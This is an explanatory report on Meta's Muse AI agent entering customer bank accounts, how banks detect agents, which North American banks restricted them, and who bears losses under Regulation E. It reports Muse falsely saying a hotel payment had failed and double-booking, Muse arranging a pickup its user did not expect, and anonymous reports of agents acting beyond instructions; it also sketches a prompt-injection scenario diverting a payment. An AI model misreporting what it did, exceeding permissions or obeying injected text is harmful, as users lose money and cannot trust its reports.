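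Muse also makes the bank's own checks less informative. A one-time code normally gives the bank some evidence that the customer is present. If the customer passes the code to Muse, it shows only that the customer gave the agent access, perhaps just to look up a balance. Confidential VM could make a disputed payment harder to investigate. With only the customer holding the key, Meta couldn't read the audit trail, and the bank would depend on the customer to provide it.

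## What banks saw in customer accounts, and how they recognise an agent

Muse's audit trail goes to the user, so a bank has to rely on what its own systems record. On 22 October 2026, about six weeks after Muse's US launch, Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that major US banks were detecting third-party agents inside customer accounts. Some of the agents had tried to do things their users apparently hadn't asked for.

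### The Axios report

In most of these cases the customer had given the agent access. Mills calls the access "unauthorized" because most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves, and the word doesn't imply a stolen password. Mills said the next day that many cases would be customers giving a password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026).

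Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. These cases are more alarming, but Mills doesn't describe any in detail or explain why the banks thought the agents had acted independently. A bank that couldn't see the customer's request could only infer this, perhaps from an odd series of actions or a customer's complaint. Customers may have wanted some of the phone calls. Someone who asks Muse to dispute a charge might expect it to ring the bank, as it rang a New York Times reporter's dental insurer in September.

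Bank executives told Axios the situation was horrifying. Much of their worry was about what an agent might do next, especially if the user had allowed it to buy things or move funds. Banks were making "day after" plans to secure accounts and restore customers' access following a serious incident. Several executives also accepted that they would need a middle ground, because customers will want to use agents.

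The people who described the detections were all anonymous. Mills doesn't say how many agents or accounts were involved, and mentions no losses. Mills lists Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks racing to contain the risk, but says only that "some" banks knew of unauthorized access. The article doesn't identify Muse, or any other agent, as one that a bank found in an account.

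### What other evidence supports it

Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). This is at most weak evidence against the report, because few banks would confirm a security problem to a second news agency within hours.

Morgan Stanley's response is harder to interpret. A spokesperson told Axios that the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", while anonymous sources said it had begun blocking third-party agents. Both could be true, because a bank can block agents as a precaution, and "rogue" may not cover an agent that the customer had given access. The Singaporean bank DBS gave a similar answer in December. *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf* (Koh and Chee, 2026) reports that DBS had seen no unauthorised access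 to customer accounts by third-party agents, but didn't comment on whether it had blocked agents. Both banks could report only the agents they recognised.

The basic claim, that customers gave agents their passwords and the agents then used them, is very plausible. Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage, had already said publicly that agents were trying to log in to its clients' accounts. The claim that some agents exceeded their instructions rests on anonymous sources, with no detailed example that others could check.

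### How many logins did Schwab block?

Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said on an earnings call on 15 October that a daily report tracked how often the firm had blocked an agent, and "it's not many". He thought this was because people weren't using agents that way in their financial lives. He also told Bloomberg TV that the firm was blocking agents dozens of times a week, according to a second-hand account in InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026).

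On 28 October, Wurster told financial advisers in Boston that Schwab might see "a particular AI agent" try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. Cohen (2026) quotes the remark in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*. It is unclear from the remark whether the range covers one agent or all of them. If it covers one, the total could be several times higher.

Either way, the numbers are small. At 50 attempts a week, an agent would have made about 350 in the seven weeks between Muse's launch and Wurster's speech, and some of those could be repeated attempts for the same client. By the time of the speech, more than 10 million people had set up Muse accounts.

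However, Schwab's count includes only the attempts it caught, so it leaves out any agent that passed for a client. The low count could mean that few clients use agents or that Schwab misses many of them. Wurster's explanation is probably at least partly right, since Schwab would have to miss the great majority of agents for their use to be common. The blocks also don't show what the agents would have done inside the accounts.

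### Has Muse moved money wrongly?

There doesn't appear to be a documented case of Muse making a wrong transfer from a bank account. The closest case involved a hotel booking in September, which Brown, a reporter for The Information, described in *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The details here come from *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written French summary that Le Fil IA published without human review.

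The reporter asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica and provided payment details. Muse said the payment had failed and the card hadn't been charged, but the charge had gone through. When the reporter showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number. It had made two bookings for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one to prevent a second bill of more than $400.

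That mistake is worrying because Muse was wrong about whether it had already paid. The same error on a bank's transfer page could lead it to send the money twice. But this was a card payment for a hotel, so it isn't evidence that Muse has mishandled a transfer. The lack of known transfer errors isn't very reassuring, because Muse was only a few months old, some banks had blocked agents, and a customer who lost $40 might never tell a reporter.

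### How a bank recognises an agent

A bank can check a visitor's network address, browser details and behaviour, and whether the visitor identifies itself as an agent. Two research teams tested these signals in 2026 on websites they built for the purpose. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents and several older kinds of bot. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Both studies came out before Muse launched, so neither tested it, though *FP-Agent* included Manus, another agent owned by Meta.

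Every connection has a network address, and commercial databases list the addresses that belong to data centres. Most customers connect through a home internet provider or a phone company, so a login from a data centre looks suspicious. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so a bank may well be able to recognise it by its address. But this signal is unreliable for other agents. For two of the cloud agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, a database classed only 1% or 2% of the addresses as belonging to data centres. An agent that runs on the customer's own laptop uses the customer's address. The signal can also wrongly flag a person, because an employee who banks through a company's private network may appear to be in a data centre.

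A website can also read browser details such as screen size, time zone and installed fonts. Wang and colleagues found that Manus consistently reported no installed fonts and a clock set to Coordinated Universal Time, which would be unusual for a customer's computer in Ohio. Agents on a person's own computer are harder to spot because they use that computer's real browser. In the same study, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and an open-source agent called Browser Use produced identical browser details on a Mac.

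Banks often remember the devices a customer has used and ask for a one-time code when a login comes from a new one. Muse's first login should trigger this check. But if the customer gives Muse the code and the bank remembers Muse's browser, the bank could treat later logins as coming from a familiar device.

Behaviour distinguished agents from people most clearly. People type unevenly, often press one key before releasing the previous one, and take far longer between keys than any of the agents did. Manus averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes, while other agents pasted whole passages or filled in a field without pressing any keys. Agents also scrolled in jumps, and some clicked a button without moving the mouse towards it. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for pasting even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.

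Wang and colleagues trained a program to sort visitors into humans and the seven agents. They measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. The program scored 0.82 with browser details alone and 0.999 with behaviour alone.

A bank can't count on results that good. Its login page has two boxes and a button, so the bank has little behaviour to study, and many customers use a password manager that fills in both boxes instantly. The bank may not recognise an agent until the agent has logged in and started moving around the account. But the bank knows a lot that the researchers didn't, such as when the customer usually logs in and whom they usually pay.

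The last signal is the identity an agent declares. An agent can give its name in the text that a browser sends with each request, or add a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake. This is the simplest way for a bank to learn which company's agent is visiting, but it is voluntary. Wang and colleagues note that some agents don't identify themselves and that many send the same generic description as an ordinary browser. A visitor that declares nothing could therefore be a customer or an agent.

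When an agent phones a call centre, the bank has none of the browser signals. Staff have the caller's number, voice and answers to security questions, but the customer may have given the agent those answers.

### What a correct password leaves open

Suppose someone logs in with the right password and one-time code, then sends $400 to a friend of the customer. The customer may have sent it, or Muse may have sent it at the customer's request. Muse may also have misread "the usual amount", which was really $40, or a thief may have stolen the password and used an agent too. The password is correct in every case, so the bank can't use it to tell which of these happened.

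Even if the bank concludes from the typing that a program made the $400 transfer, it still doesn't know whether the customer agreed to the payment. One bank executive told Mills that it was a struggle both to tell agents apart and to know whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access to the account on its own. The problem arises partly because banks built their defences for humans, not for agents using a customer's own credentials, according to a panel's warning reported in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

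The customer may not be sure what they agreed to either. In late September, Muse negotiated the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto. It agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported soon afterwards that Meta was investigating and that it was still unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Robb later said that a standing message setting had allowed the arrangement, but that he had expected Muse to ask again before a visit, according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026).

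No bank was involved, but the same thing could happen with a standing permission to pay bills. A customer could turn it on in September, forget about it, and honestly deny agreeing to a November payment.

Banks also have to decide how to treat an agent once they have recognised it. In November, DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, said every bank now had to check whether its terms should treat a customer's agent as the customer or as a third party, according to Koh and Chee.

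### Missed agents and wrongly blocked customers

Existing tools miss many agents. Cloudflare's bot detection, which many websites use, caught only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested. OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tried, including combinations of tools. Yet both teams could tell the agents from people when they analysed the data themselves, so the traffic contained useful evidence that the defences did not act on.

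A large bank could probably do better than those defences, since it can pay for stronger tools than the free ones Fayolle and colleagues tested. But it would also face a harder problem than the researchers did, because it has to deal with millions of customers and with agents that may change after any update. The human visits in the Fayolle study came from just two laptops, and the 56 students in the Wang study all attended one university. Wang and colleagues also tested their program on the same agents and tasks they had used to train it.

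Even a small error rate would affect many customers. A bank might have a million customer logins and 200 agent logins a day. If its system caught 95% of the agent logins and wrongly flagged one customer login in a thousand, it would stop 190 agent logins but also flag 1,000 customer logins. About five in six flagged logins would therefore come from people. A less strict system would flag fewer customers but let more agents through.

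Banks would flag some customers by mistake more often than others. A customer who uses a screen reader may move between buttons without a mouse, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once, so either could look like an agent. Asking flagged customers for another one-time code would be gentler than blocking them, though less effective against agents.

Darwinium, which sells fraud prevention and so benefits if banks think their tools are inadequate, surveyed 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the US and UK, 40% of them from banks and fintechs. Among the banks, 52% couldn't distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. Among all respondents, 48% allowed legitimate agents by default and relied on monitoring afterwards, while 31% blocked any they hadn't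 explicitly permitted.

Darwinium also puts the average revenue lost by blocking legitimate bots at $3 million a year per organisation. That figure is based on respondents' own estimates and covers other industries as well as banks. It concerns blocked bots, so it doesn't show how often banks lock out their own customers.

### OCBC's block in Singapore

OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, uses safeguards to detect agents and keep them out of its internet and mobile banking. In a test that Koh and Chee published in The Straits Times in December 2026, Muse reached the login page but did not enter the account. They don't report an attempt to log in, so the test doesn't show whether OCBC would have blocked one.

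The test is still useful evidence, because OCBC meant to keep agents away from the login page and Muse reached it anyway. But reaching that page doesn't give an agent access to any money. OCBC could still refuse the login, end the session if the visitor behaved like an agent, or hold a transfer to a new payee. One newspaper's test of one agent at one bank is also too little to estimate how often such blocks fail.

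## What each US and Canadian bank restricted

OCBC's block in Singapore followed a series of announcements in North America. JPMorgan Chase made the first on 13 October 2026, five weeks after Muse's US launch. By 29 October, the press had linked six large US firms and four Canadian banks to restrictions on outside AI agents. The banks' own statements differ considerably, though headlines tended to describe them all as "blocking" agents. Citi ruled out any login by an agent, Bank of America talked mostly about money leaving an account, and Wells Fargo doesn't appear to have made a public statement.

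### Block, new terms, warning or read-only access

Reports used words like "block", "ban" and "restrict" for four different measures.

With a technical block, the bank refuses the login or ends the session. Even if a customer has given Muse their bank password, Muse can't get in, at least when the bank recognises it as an agent.

When a bank restricts AI agents through its terms of service, Muse might still be able to log in, but the customer would be breaking their agreement with the bank by letting it.

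In a warning, a bank asks customers not to share their passwords. The warning doesn't change the login page or the agreement, and it works only if customers follow it.

A limit to read-only access rules out payments and transfers, but Muse's Plaid connection could carry on under it.

JPMorgan used more than one of these measures. New terms of service are the hardest of the four to confirm. Mills reported on 22 October that banks were rapidly rewriting their terms because they struggled to tell people from bots, but didn't identify a bank that had finished. None of the public statements described here announces new terms. Many banks may not have needed them, since most already required customers to log in themselves.

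### JPMorgan Chase

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said on the bank's third-quarter earnings call on 13 October that it would not allow "just any outside agent to come in inside the company" because that was too risky for clients and for JPMorgan. He was worried about "rogue agents", which might number in the thousands. JPMorgan was building its own tools to protect customers and would keep outside agents out until those tools were ready, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

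JPMorgan's refusal was firm but not necessarily permanent. The words "just any" don't rule out agents that the bank has approved, and the mention of new tools suggests that it expected to revisit the question. According to Cohen, a spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank "currently" blocks external agents from acting for retail customers. That statement doesn't cover business customers.

A spokesperson then gave Fortune a more exact version, which Hong published on 15 October. The spokesperson said that when JPMorgan detects a third-party agent trying to enter accounts with customers' banking credentials, "we do not allow it". This describes a technical block that requires the bank to detect the agent and depends on how the agent gets in, not what it would do there. JPMorgan would refuse Muse at the login page even if the customer only wanted to know a balance, but would let Muse get the same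 balance through an open banking provider.

A week later, EconoTimes wrote that JPMorgan was blocking "some" credential-sharing services. The spokesperson's statement contains no such limit, so the bank's policy is probably broader. In practice, it may still block only some agents, because the bank has to recognise an agent before it can block it.

A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone, which is advice banks gave long before AI agents existed.

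It's unclear whether Dimon named Muse. Fortune's headline named it, but the remarks that Hong quotes don't mention it. Cohen writes that CNBC's report cited Muse and Instinct, another personal AI agent, as examples, but either Dimon or CNBC could have supplied them. The spokesperson's statement to Fortune refers only to third-party agents.

### Bank of America

Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, said in a CNBC interview about agents on 14 October that the bank felt strongly that a person should be involved and give authorization before money leaves an account. The bank wanted to avoid a customer reporting that money had gone, that they didn't know why or where, and that an agent had done it. The Chinese news agency 财联社 includes these remarks in *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), its summary of a Financial Times report. According to Albu, Bank of America was limiting agents' access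 to consumer deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments that AI authorized.

Accounts differ on how far Bank of America went. 财联社 writes that Moynihan hinted at a restriction, while 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, reports in *划清界限* (2026) that the bank barred agents from moving money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) goes further, listing the bank among four firms that turn away customers who give an agent their login.

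Moynihan's published words support a restriction on moving money, but they don't establish that the bank refuses every login by an agent. For example, the bank could meet his demand for human authorization by letting Muse log in and prepare a $400 transfer, then holding the money until the customer confirms it. This is only one possible reading, and the bank may have been blocking logins without saying so.

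The bank later sent customers an email titled "Protecting your finances in the AI world", which warned them not to give their login details to AI agents. 송 (2026) describes the email in *뱅크오브아메리카, AI 에이전트에 로그인 정보 넘기지 말라 경고…JP모건은 이미 차단*, a Korean article published on 3 November and based on ZDNet's reporting. ZDNet explained that customers' accounts could be at risk if an agent made financial decisions for them or was involved in a data breach.

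The email is broader than Moynihan's remarks because it applies to an agent that only checks a balance. But it is a warning, so it isn't evidence of a technical block. ZDNet gave Muse, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Dots as examples of agents, but neither Moynihan's quoted remarks nor the title of the email mentions Muse.

### Charles Schwab

Schwab has the best-documented technical block of the US firms. At a business update on 15 October, chief executive Rick Wurster said the firm was "blocking unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients". He called such logins an unsafe way to access Schwab and said the block protected both clients and the firm. On 28 October, he told financial advisers that Schwab did it "using technology". The regular counts of blocked attempts, which ran to dozens a week, also make it fairly clear that Schwab actually blocked agents rather than only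 prohibiting them.

Wurster gave Bloomberg another reason in the same week as the business update. He said that neither the client nor the firm can control a third-party agent, and that nobody had a clear answer about who would be responsible if something went wrong, according to 金融界.

Schwab allows AI models some access. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial of a connection on which Schwab controls the authentication. Wurster also said that some clients were already trading through AI models. Schwab's general rule is therefore slightly looser than read-only access, since it can allow trades while forbidding transfers. Clients who use Muse with a Schwab password can neither trade nor transfer money through it.

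InternetUA reports, at second hand, that Wurster said Schwab was blocking attempts to use Muse for financial transactions. PYMNTS also reports that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Wurster may well have named Muse on television, but neither outlet quotes his exact words. In the remarks Cohen quotes directly, Wurster refers only to "one of the different agents" and "a particular AI agent".

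### Citi

By 17 October, the Financial Times had reported that Citi does not allow third-party AI agents or assistants to log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions directly in its digital banking platforms. Citi said this was to safeguard customers' accounts and information. Customers can still give certain open banking providers limited, read-only access.

Citi's statement is the most complete from a US bank. It covers both logging in and moving money, and it identifies the route that stays open, though the word "certain" means a customer can't assume that Citi accepts every aggregator. Citi did not explain how it enforces the rule, so it's uncertain how much enforcement depends on detecting agents and how much on customers following the policy. The published wording covers agents in general, and news reports mention Muse as background.

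Citi and JPMorgan both object to agents logging in at all, so PYMNTS's headline understates what they did. It describes a bar on moving money, which might suggest that an agent may log in only to view an account.

If the user who was $40 short for Friday's electricity bill has an account at Citi, Muse can still warn about the shortfall, provided its data connection is on Citi's accepted list. It can't log in to Citi and move $40 from savings. The restriction doesn't mention purchases with a Citi card at a shop's checkout, which take place outside Citi's website.

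### Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo

Almost none of the evidence about these two banks comes from the banks themselves. Anonymous sources told Mills about Morgan Stanley's block but gave no starting date, and the bank's spokesperson didn't confirm it. Morgan Stanley probably did restrict agents, but its exact rule and its own reason are not public.

It is less certain that Wells Fargo restricted agents. Mills listed it among the banks "racing to contain" the risks from agents, but named only Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi as restricting access. On 3 November, 송 included Wells Fargo in a list of banks restricting third-party agents, but did not describe the restriction or quote the bank.

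A bank can worry about agents, and even plan for an incident, without stopping any customer from using them. Wells Fargo's unexplained inclusion in one list is not enough evidence to say that it blocked agents, though it may have done so quietly, since many banks prefer not to discuss their defences. Neither bank appears to have named Muse in public.

### What US banks told regulators about deposits

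The US banks talked publicly about protecting customers. According to the Financial Times report that Albu and 财联社 relay, they also raised with regulators the commercial concern that agents might move customers' idle cash into accounts that pay more interest.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said the average US checking account paid 0.1% a year, while an AI assistant might move the money to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A $10,000 balance would then earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together held about $1.6 trillion in deposits that paid no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

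A rule against agents moving money would therefore protect the banks' profits as well as their customers. This is a reason to be a little sceptical of the public explanations, but it doesn't make the security concern false. The restrictions would also only partly protect deposits, because an agent with read-only access could still point out a better rate to the customer, who could then make the transfer.

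The evidence doesn't show how much weight each bank gave to either concern. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, so they put little pressure on the banks to allow agents.

### Royal Bank of Canada

RBC, Canada's largest bank, announced its decision in stages. In the week of 19 October, chief executive Dave McKay said on Bloomberg TV that RBC was considering blocking Muse from customer information. The bank had not yet made a final decision, according to Chouiekh (2026) in *RBC’s AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents*. Bruce Ross, who leads the bank's AI work, was concerned about agents entering customer accounts and moving money without the right safeguards.

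RBC told staff in a memo on 27 October that, after a full security review, it had decided to block third-party personal AI agents from direct access to its authenticated digital properties. Naim Kazmi, head of technology and operations, and Erica Nielsen, head of personal banking, signed the memo, which described the risk to clients as potentially unacceptable. Agents might do things customers didn't expect and could expose someone to legal liability. Bloomberg reported the memo, and *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes it.

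In a LinkedIn post that evening, McKay acknowledged the benefits of using AI to save time, but said that "nothing is more important than the security of client information". McKay also wrote that "trust will matter as much as capability" if AI was to spread into the broader economy.

On 28 October, RBC spokesperson Jeff Lanthier confirmed the block. He acknowledged that the decision might disappoint the small portion of clients who use these tools, and said RBC had made it with safety and security in mind, BNN Bloomberg reported. The reported parts of his statement don't include legal liability, which was one of the reasons given in the memo. RBC may have thought that customers would care more about safety, but the memo is a fuller account of why it acted.

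RBC's wording is narrower than 凤凰网's description of a complete ban on agents accessing the bank's systems. "Authenticated" limits the block to pages behind the login, so Muse could presumably still look up a mortgage rate on RBC's public site. "Direct" may mean that the block also doesn't cover an agent that receives data through another company, though RBC didn't promise to allow this. The bank gave no technical details, so outsiders can't tell how well the block works.

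Among Canadian banks, the evidence of singling out Muse is strongest for RBC. Both Chouiekh and 凤凰网 report that McKay spoke of blocking it, but neither quotes the remark word for word, and McKay may have been answering a question about Muse. 凤凰网 says the ban in the memo includes Muse, but the memo passages it quotes and Lanthier's public statement refer to agents generally.

### Bank of Montreal, CIBC and TD

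On the day of RBC's public confirmation, Bank of Montreal (BMO) spokesperson John Fenton said that, to protect clients, the bank keeps AI agents out of its digital properties and doesn't let them make transactions.

BMO's wording is broader than RBC's. It isn't limited to third-party agents or to pages behind the login, so read literally, it would also keep agents off BMO's public website, though the short statement may just be loosely worded. Fenton described a rule already in force but didn't say when it began. BMO could have adopted it that week in response to Muse or been applying an older rule about automated access.

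CIBC and TD had not given the Canadian Press their positions by the time it published its story on 28 October. That afternoon, Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow* reported that some banks were banning agents like Muse while others were taking initial steps to limit them. By the next morning, Lagerquist was listing CIBC and TD alongside RBC and BMO as banks blocking personal AI agents for safety and security reasons.

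The banks said they "will block" agents from directly accessing accounts and other client information, according to Lagerquist. The future tense suggests that at least one of the four may not have started blocking yet. MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) also listed CIBC, RBC and TD on 2 November, but in the present tense. The two reports may draw on the same statements, so the second adds only modest support.

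CIBC and TD therefore probably decided to block agents, but it is much less clear what they would do about read-only connections. Lagerquist refers to agents "like" Muse, but that is the reporter's wording, and BMO, CIBC and TD do not name Muse in any published quotation.

### Scotiabank and National Bank

Neither Scotiabank nor National Bank appears to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The Canadian Press was waiting for comment from both on 28 October, and Lagerquist's list the next day included neither. MobileSyrup mentions "other banks" besides CIBC, RBC and TD, but this most likely refers to BMO. Global News' phrase about banks taking initial steps could apply to either bank, though nothing ties it to them.

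The two banks might still block agents without announcing it, or already have terms that forbid customers from sharing a password. A customer of either bank would have to ask it before giving Muse a login.

### The position in early December 2026

No bank in either country appears to have publicly withdrawn its restriction by early December, so the October statements and Bank of America's later email are still the best guide to each bank's policy.

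Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, reports that banks were tightening controls on the AI agents they run themselves, to stop those agents from acting outside their safeguards. It doesn't report a new restriction on customers who use Muse.

The table gives the date of the first public statement or report, so a bank may have acted earlier. The Muse column shows whether the bank itself named Muse in what it published.

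| Institution | Date in 2026 | Restriction | Kind of measure | Reason given | Did the bank name Muse? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Refuses agents that log in with customers' credentials; supports data sharing through open banking | Technical block, plus a password warning | Risk to clients and the bank | Unclear for Dimon; the spokesperson did not | Hong; Mills |
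| Bank of America | 14 October | Limits agents' access to deposits and wants a person to authorize payments | Limit on moving money, then a warning by email | Untraceable payments and unsettled liability | No, the press did | Albu; 송 |
| Charles Schwab | 15 October | Stops agents logging in for clients | Technical block | Safety and lack of control over agents | Reportedly, but only in paraphrase | Cohen; InternetUA |
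| Citi | By 17 October | No agent logins or transactions; read-only access through certain providers | Ban with no stated method, plus a read-only route | Protecting accounts and information | No, the press did | Albu |
| Morgan Stanley | 22 October | Blocks third-party agents, according to anonymous sources | Technical block, without the bank's confirmation | None in public | No | Mills |
| Wells Fargo | 22 October | Unclear | None confirmed | None in public | No | Mills; 송 |
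| RBC | 27 October | No direct access for third-party personal agents to pages behind the login | Block with no stated method | Safety, unexpected actions and legal liability | Reportedly McKay did; the public statement did not | 凤凰网; BNN Bloomberg |
| BMO | 28 October | No access to digital properties and no transactions | Ban with no stated method | Protecting clients | No, the press did | BNN Bloomberg |
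| CIBC | 29 October | No direct access to accounts | Block with no stated method | Safety and security | No published quotation; the press did | Lagerquist; MobileSyrup |
| TD | 29 October | No direct access to accounts | Block with no stated method | Safety and security | No published quotation; the press did | Lagerquist; MobileSyrup |
| Scotiabank | None | No public decision found | None confirmed | None | No | BNN Bloomberg |
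| National Bank | None | No public decision found | None confirmed | None | No | BNN Bloomberg |

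## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money wrongly

In October, Bank of America's chief executive worried about customers reporting that their money was gone and that an agent had sent it. US law often limits a customer's loss to $50 if a thief sends the money, but a customer who lends a brother the password normally bears the whole loss if he sends too much. It is unclear which case Muse resembles. According to *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the banks' new terms (Colliander, 2026), no US court or regulator had decided by late November whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer has authorized.

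### Regulation E

Regulation E, a federal rule, limits what US consumers can lose through unauthorized electronic transfers. It covers ordinary transfers and bill payments on a bank's website. A transfer counts as unauthorized only if someone other than the customer starts it without "actual authority" and the customer receives no benefit from it.

A large exception applies when the person who starts a transfer got the "access device" (a card, code or other means of access to the account) from the customer. The transfer then doesn't count as unauthorized unless the customer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) expressly includes a username and password in its definition of an access device.

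The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, reads the exception strictly. If a customer gives a family member or co-worker the means of access and permission to make transfers, and that person exceeds that permission, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes the customer "fully liable" until the bank is notified that the permission has ended. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but this comment remains in effect. It is one of the regulation's official interpretations, which carry more weight than ordinary guidance.

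Customers can notify the bank in person, by phone or in writing, and only have to take reasonable steps to inform it. After that, they owe nothing for new transfers by the person they named. Telling Muse to stop, or deleting the password it stored, doesn't count as notice to the bank. Changing the bank password should lock Muse out, but the bank may not treat that as notice, because people change passwords for many reasons.

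For transfers that do count as unauthorized, the customer's liability depends on how quickly they report the problem. These are the limits in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, which was current to 10 June 2026:

| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the access device is lost or stolen | $50 |
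| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | No limit on transfers between the end of the 60 days and the report, in addition to any amount owed under the first two limits |

The bank can charge the customer for the later transfers only if it shows that a prompt report would have prevented them. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, doesn't raise any of the limits, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. The first two limits don't apply if a criminal takes money without an access device, such as by using the account and routing numbers to request a debit. In that case, a customer who reports the debit within 60 days of the statement owes nothing.

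A lot therefore depends on whether a court would see giving Muse a password as more like writing a PIN on a card or giving the PIN to a brother. Writing it on a card doesn't affect the customer's protection, but giving it to a brother may leave the customer with none until they notify the bank. The comparison with the brother seems closer, because the customer wants Muse to use the password.

### Does software count as a "person"?

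Regulation E, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, defines a person as a natural person or an organization, such as a corporation or partnership, and Muse is neither. Before Muse launched, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) said that nobody can hold an agent itself legally responsible under existing US law.

The exception applies only to a person who received the access device. Meta, as a corporation, may count as a person even if Muse doesn't, and it keeps the password on its computers. A bank could therefore argue that the customer gave the access device to Meta, which then used it through Muse. It could also argue that Muse is just a tool, so the customer started the transfer, much as they would by scheduling a payment. On that view, no other person is involved, and the transfer can't be unauthorized.

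Customers could reply that they never told the tool to send that amount, and that the CFPB's examples are people, who can understand a limit and choose to ignore it. That is reasonable, but it has to overcome both of the bank's arguments. The "person" question probably matters less for an ordinary mistake by the agent than when a criminal is involved, because the customer bears the loss from an ordinary mistake if either of the bank's arguments succeeds.

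### Told to pay $180, the agent sends $1,800

Suppose the user with the $180 electricity bill lets Muse pay it through the bank's website. This time the account has enough money, and $1,800 goes out instead of $180.

In the first variant, Muse misreads the $180 bill and sends the electricity company $1,800. The bank probably owes nothing. The customer gave Muse the password and wanted it to pay this company, so the extra $1,620 looks like a payment by someone who exceeded their authority. The customer also gets a benefit, a $1,620 credit with the company, and asking for a refund is probably the quickest way to get the money back. If Muse had instead paid a stranger with a similar name, the customer could lose the full $1,800 and still owe $180 for electricity.

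The customer might have a claim against Meta for negligence or breach of contract, and the approval request would be important evidence. If it showed $180 and Muse then sent $1,800, the customer would have a fairly good argument that Meta's product failed. If it showed $1,800 and the customer tapped "approve" without reading it, Meta could argue that the safeguard worked as designed, and the bank could argue that the customer had authorized the exact amount.

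In the second variant, Muse opens a web page while looking up the bill. A criminal has hidden text on the page that gives a new payee for the electricity company and a balance of $1,800. Muse adds the payee and sends the money to the criminal.

The customer can argue that the criminal used Muse to start this transfer without authority and never received the password from the customer. If malware on the customer's laptop had made the payment, few people would think the customer had authorized it. The bank can answer that the customer gave Muse the password it used. If a scammer had fooled the customer's brother into sending the $1,800, the CFPB's comment would leave the loss with the customer.

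Both comparisons are plausible. The customer would owe $50 after a prompt report if a court accepted the first, and the full $1,800 if it accepted the second. This is the least settled of the three variants. Meta would have trouble claiming that the attack was unforeseeable, since it built defences against prompt injection and pays people to find such attacks. But those defences would help it argue that it had taken reasonable care.

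In the third variant, a thief steals the password from Meta's storage, logs in to the bank and sends $1,800 to another account. The customer has a much stronger case, because they gave the password to Muse and not to the thief. The transfer should count as unauthorized. A customer who reports the theft within two business days of learning about it owes $50, and the bank bears the rest. The bank might then try to recover the $1,750 from Meta.

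Reporting late can cost the customer more only if the thief takes money after the first two business days. Suppose a customer learns of the theft on Monday but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief took all $1,800 on Tuesday, within those two days, the customer still owes only $50. If the thief took $300 on Tuesday and $1,500 on Thursday, the customer owes $500 and the bank bears $1,300.

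A bank might argue that the CFPB's comment on fraud doesn't apply, because it covers access devices that a criminal obtained "from the consumer" and this thief got the password from Meta. That argument looks weak, because the basic definition of an unauthorized transfer doesn't require the thief to have taken anything from the customer. The case would be harder, and more like the prompt injection, if the thief hijacked Muse and had it make the payment without seeing the password.

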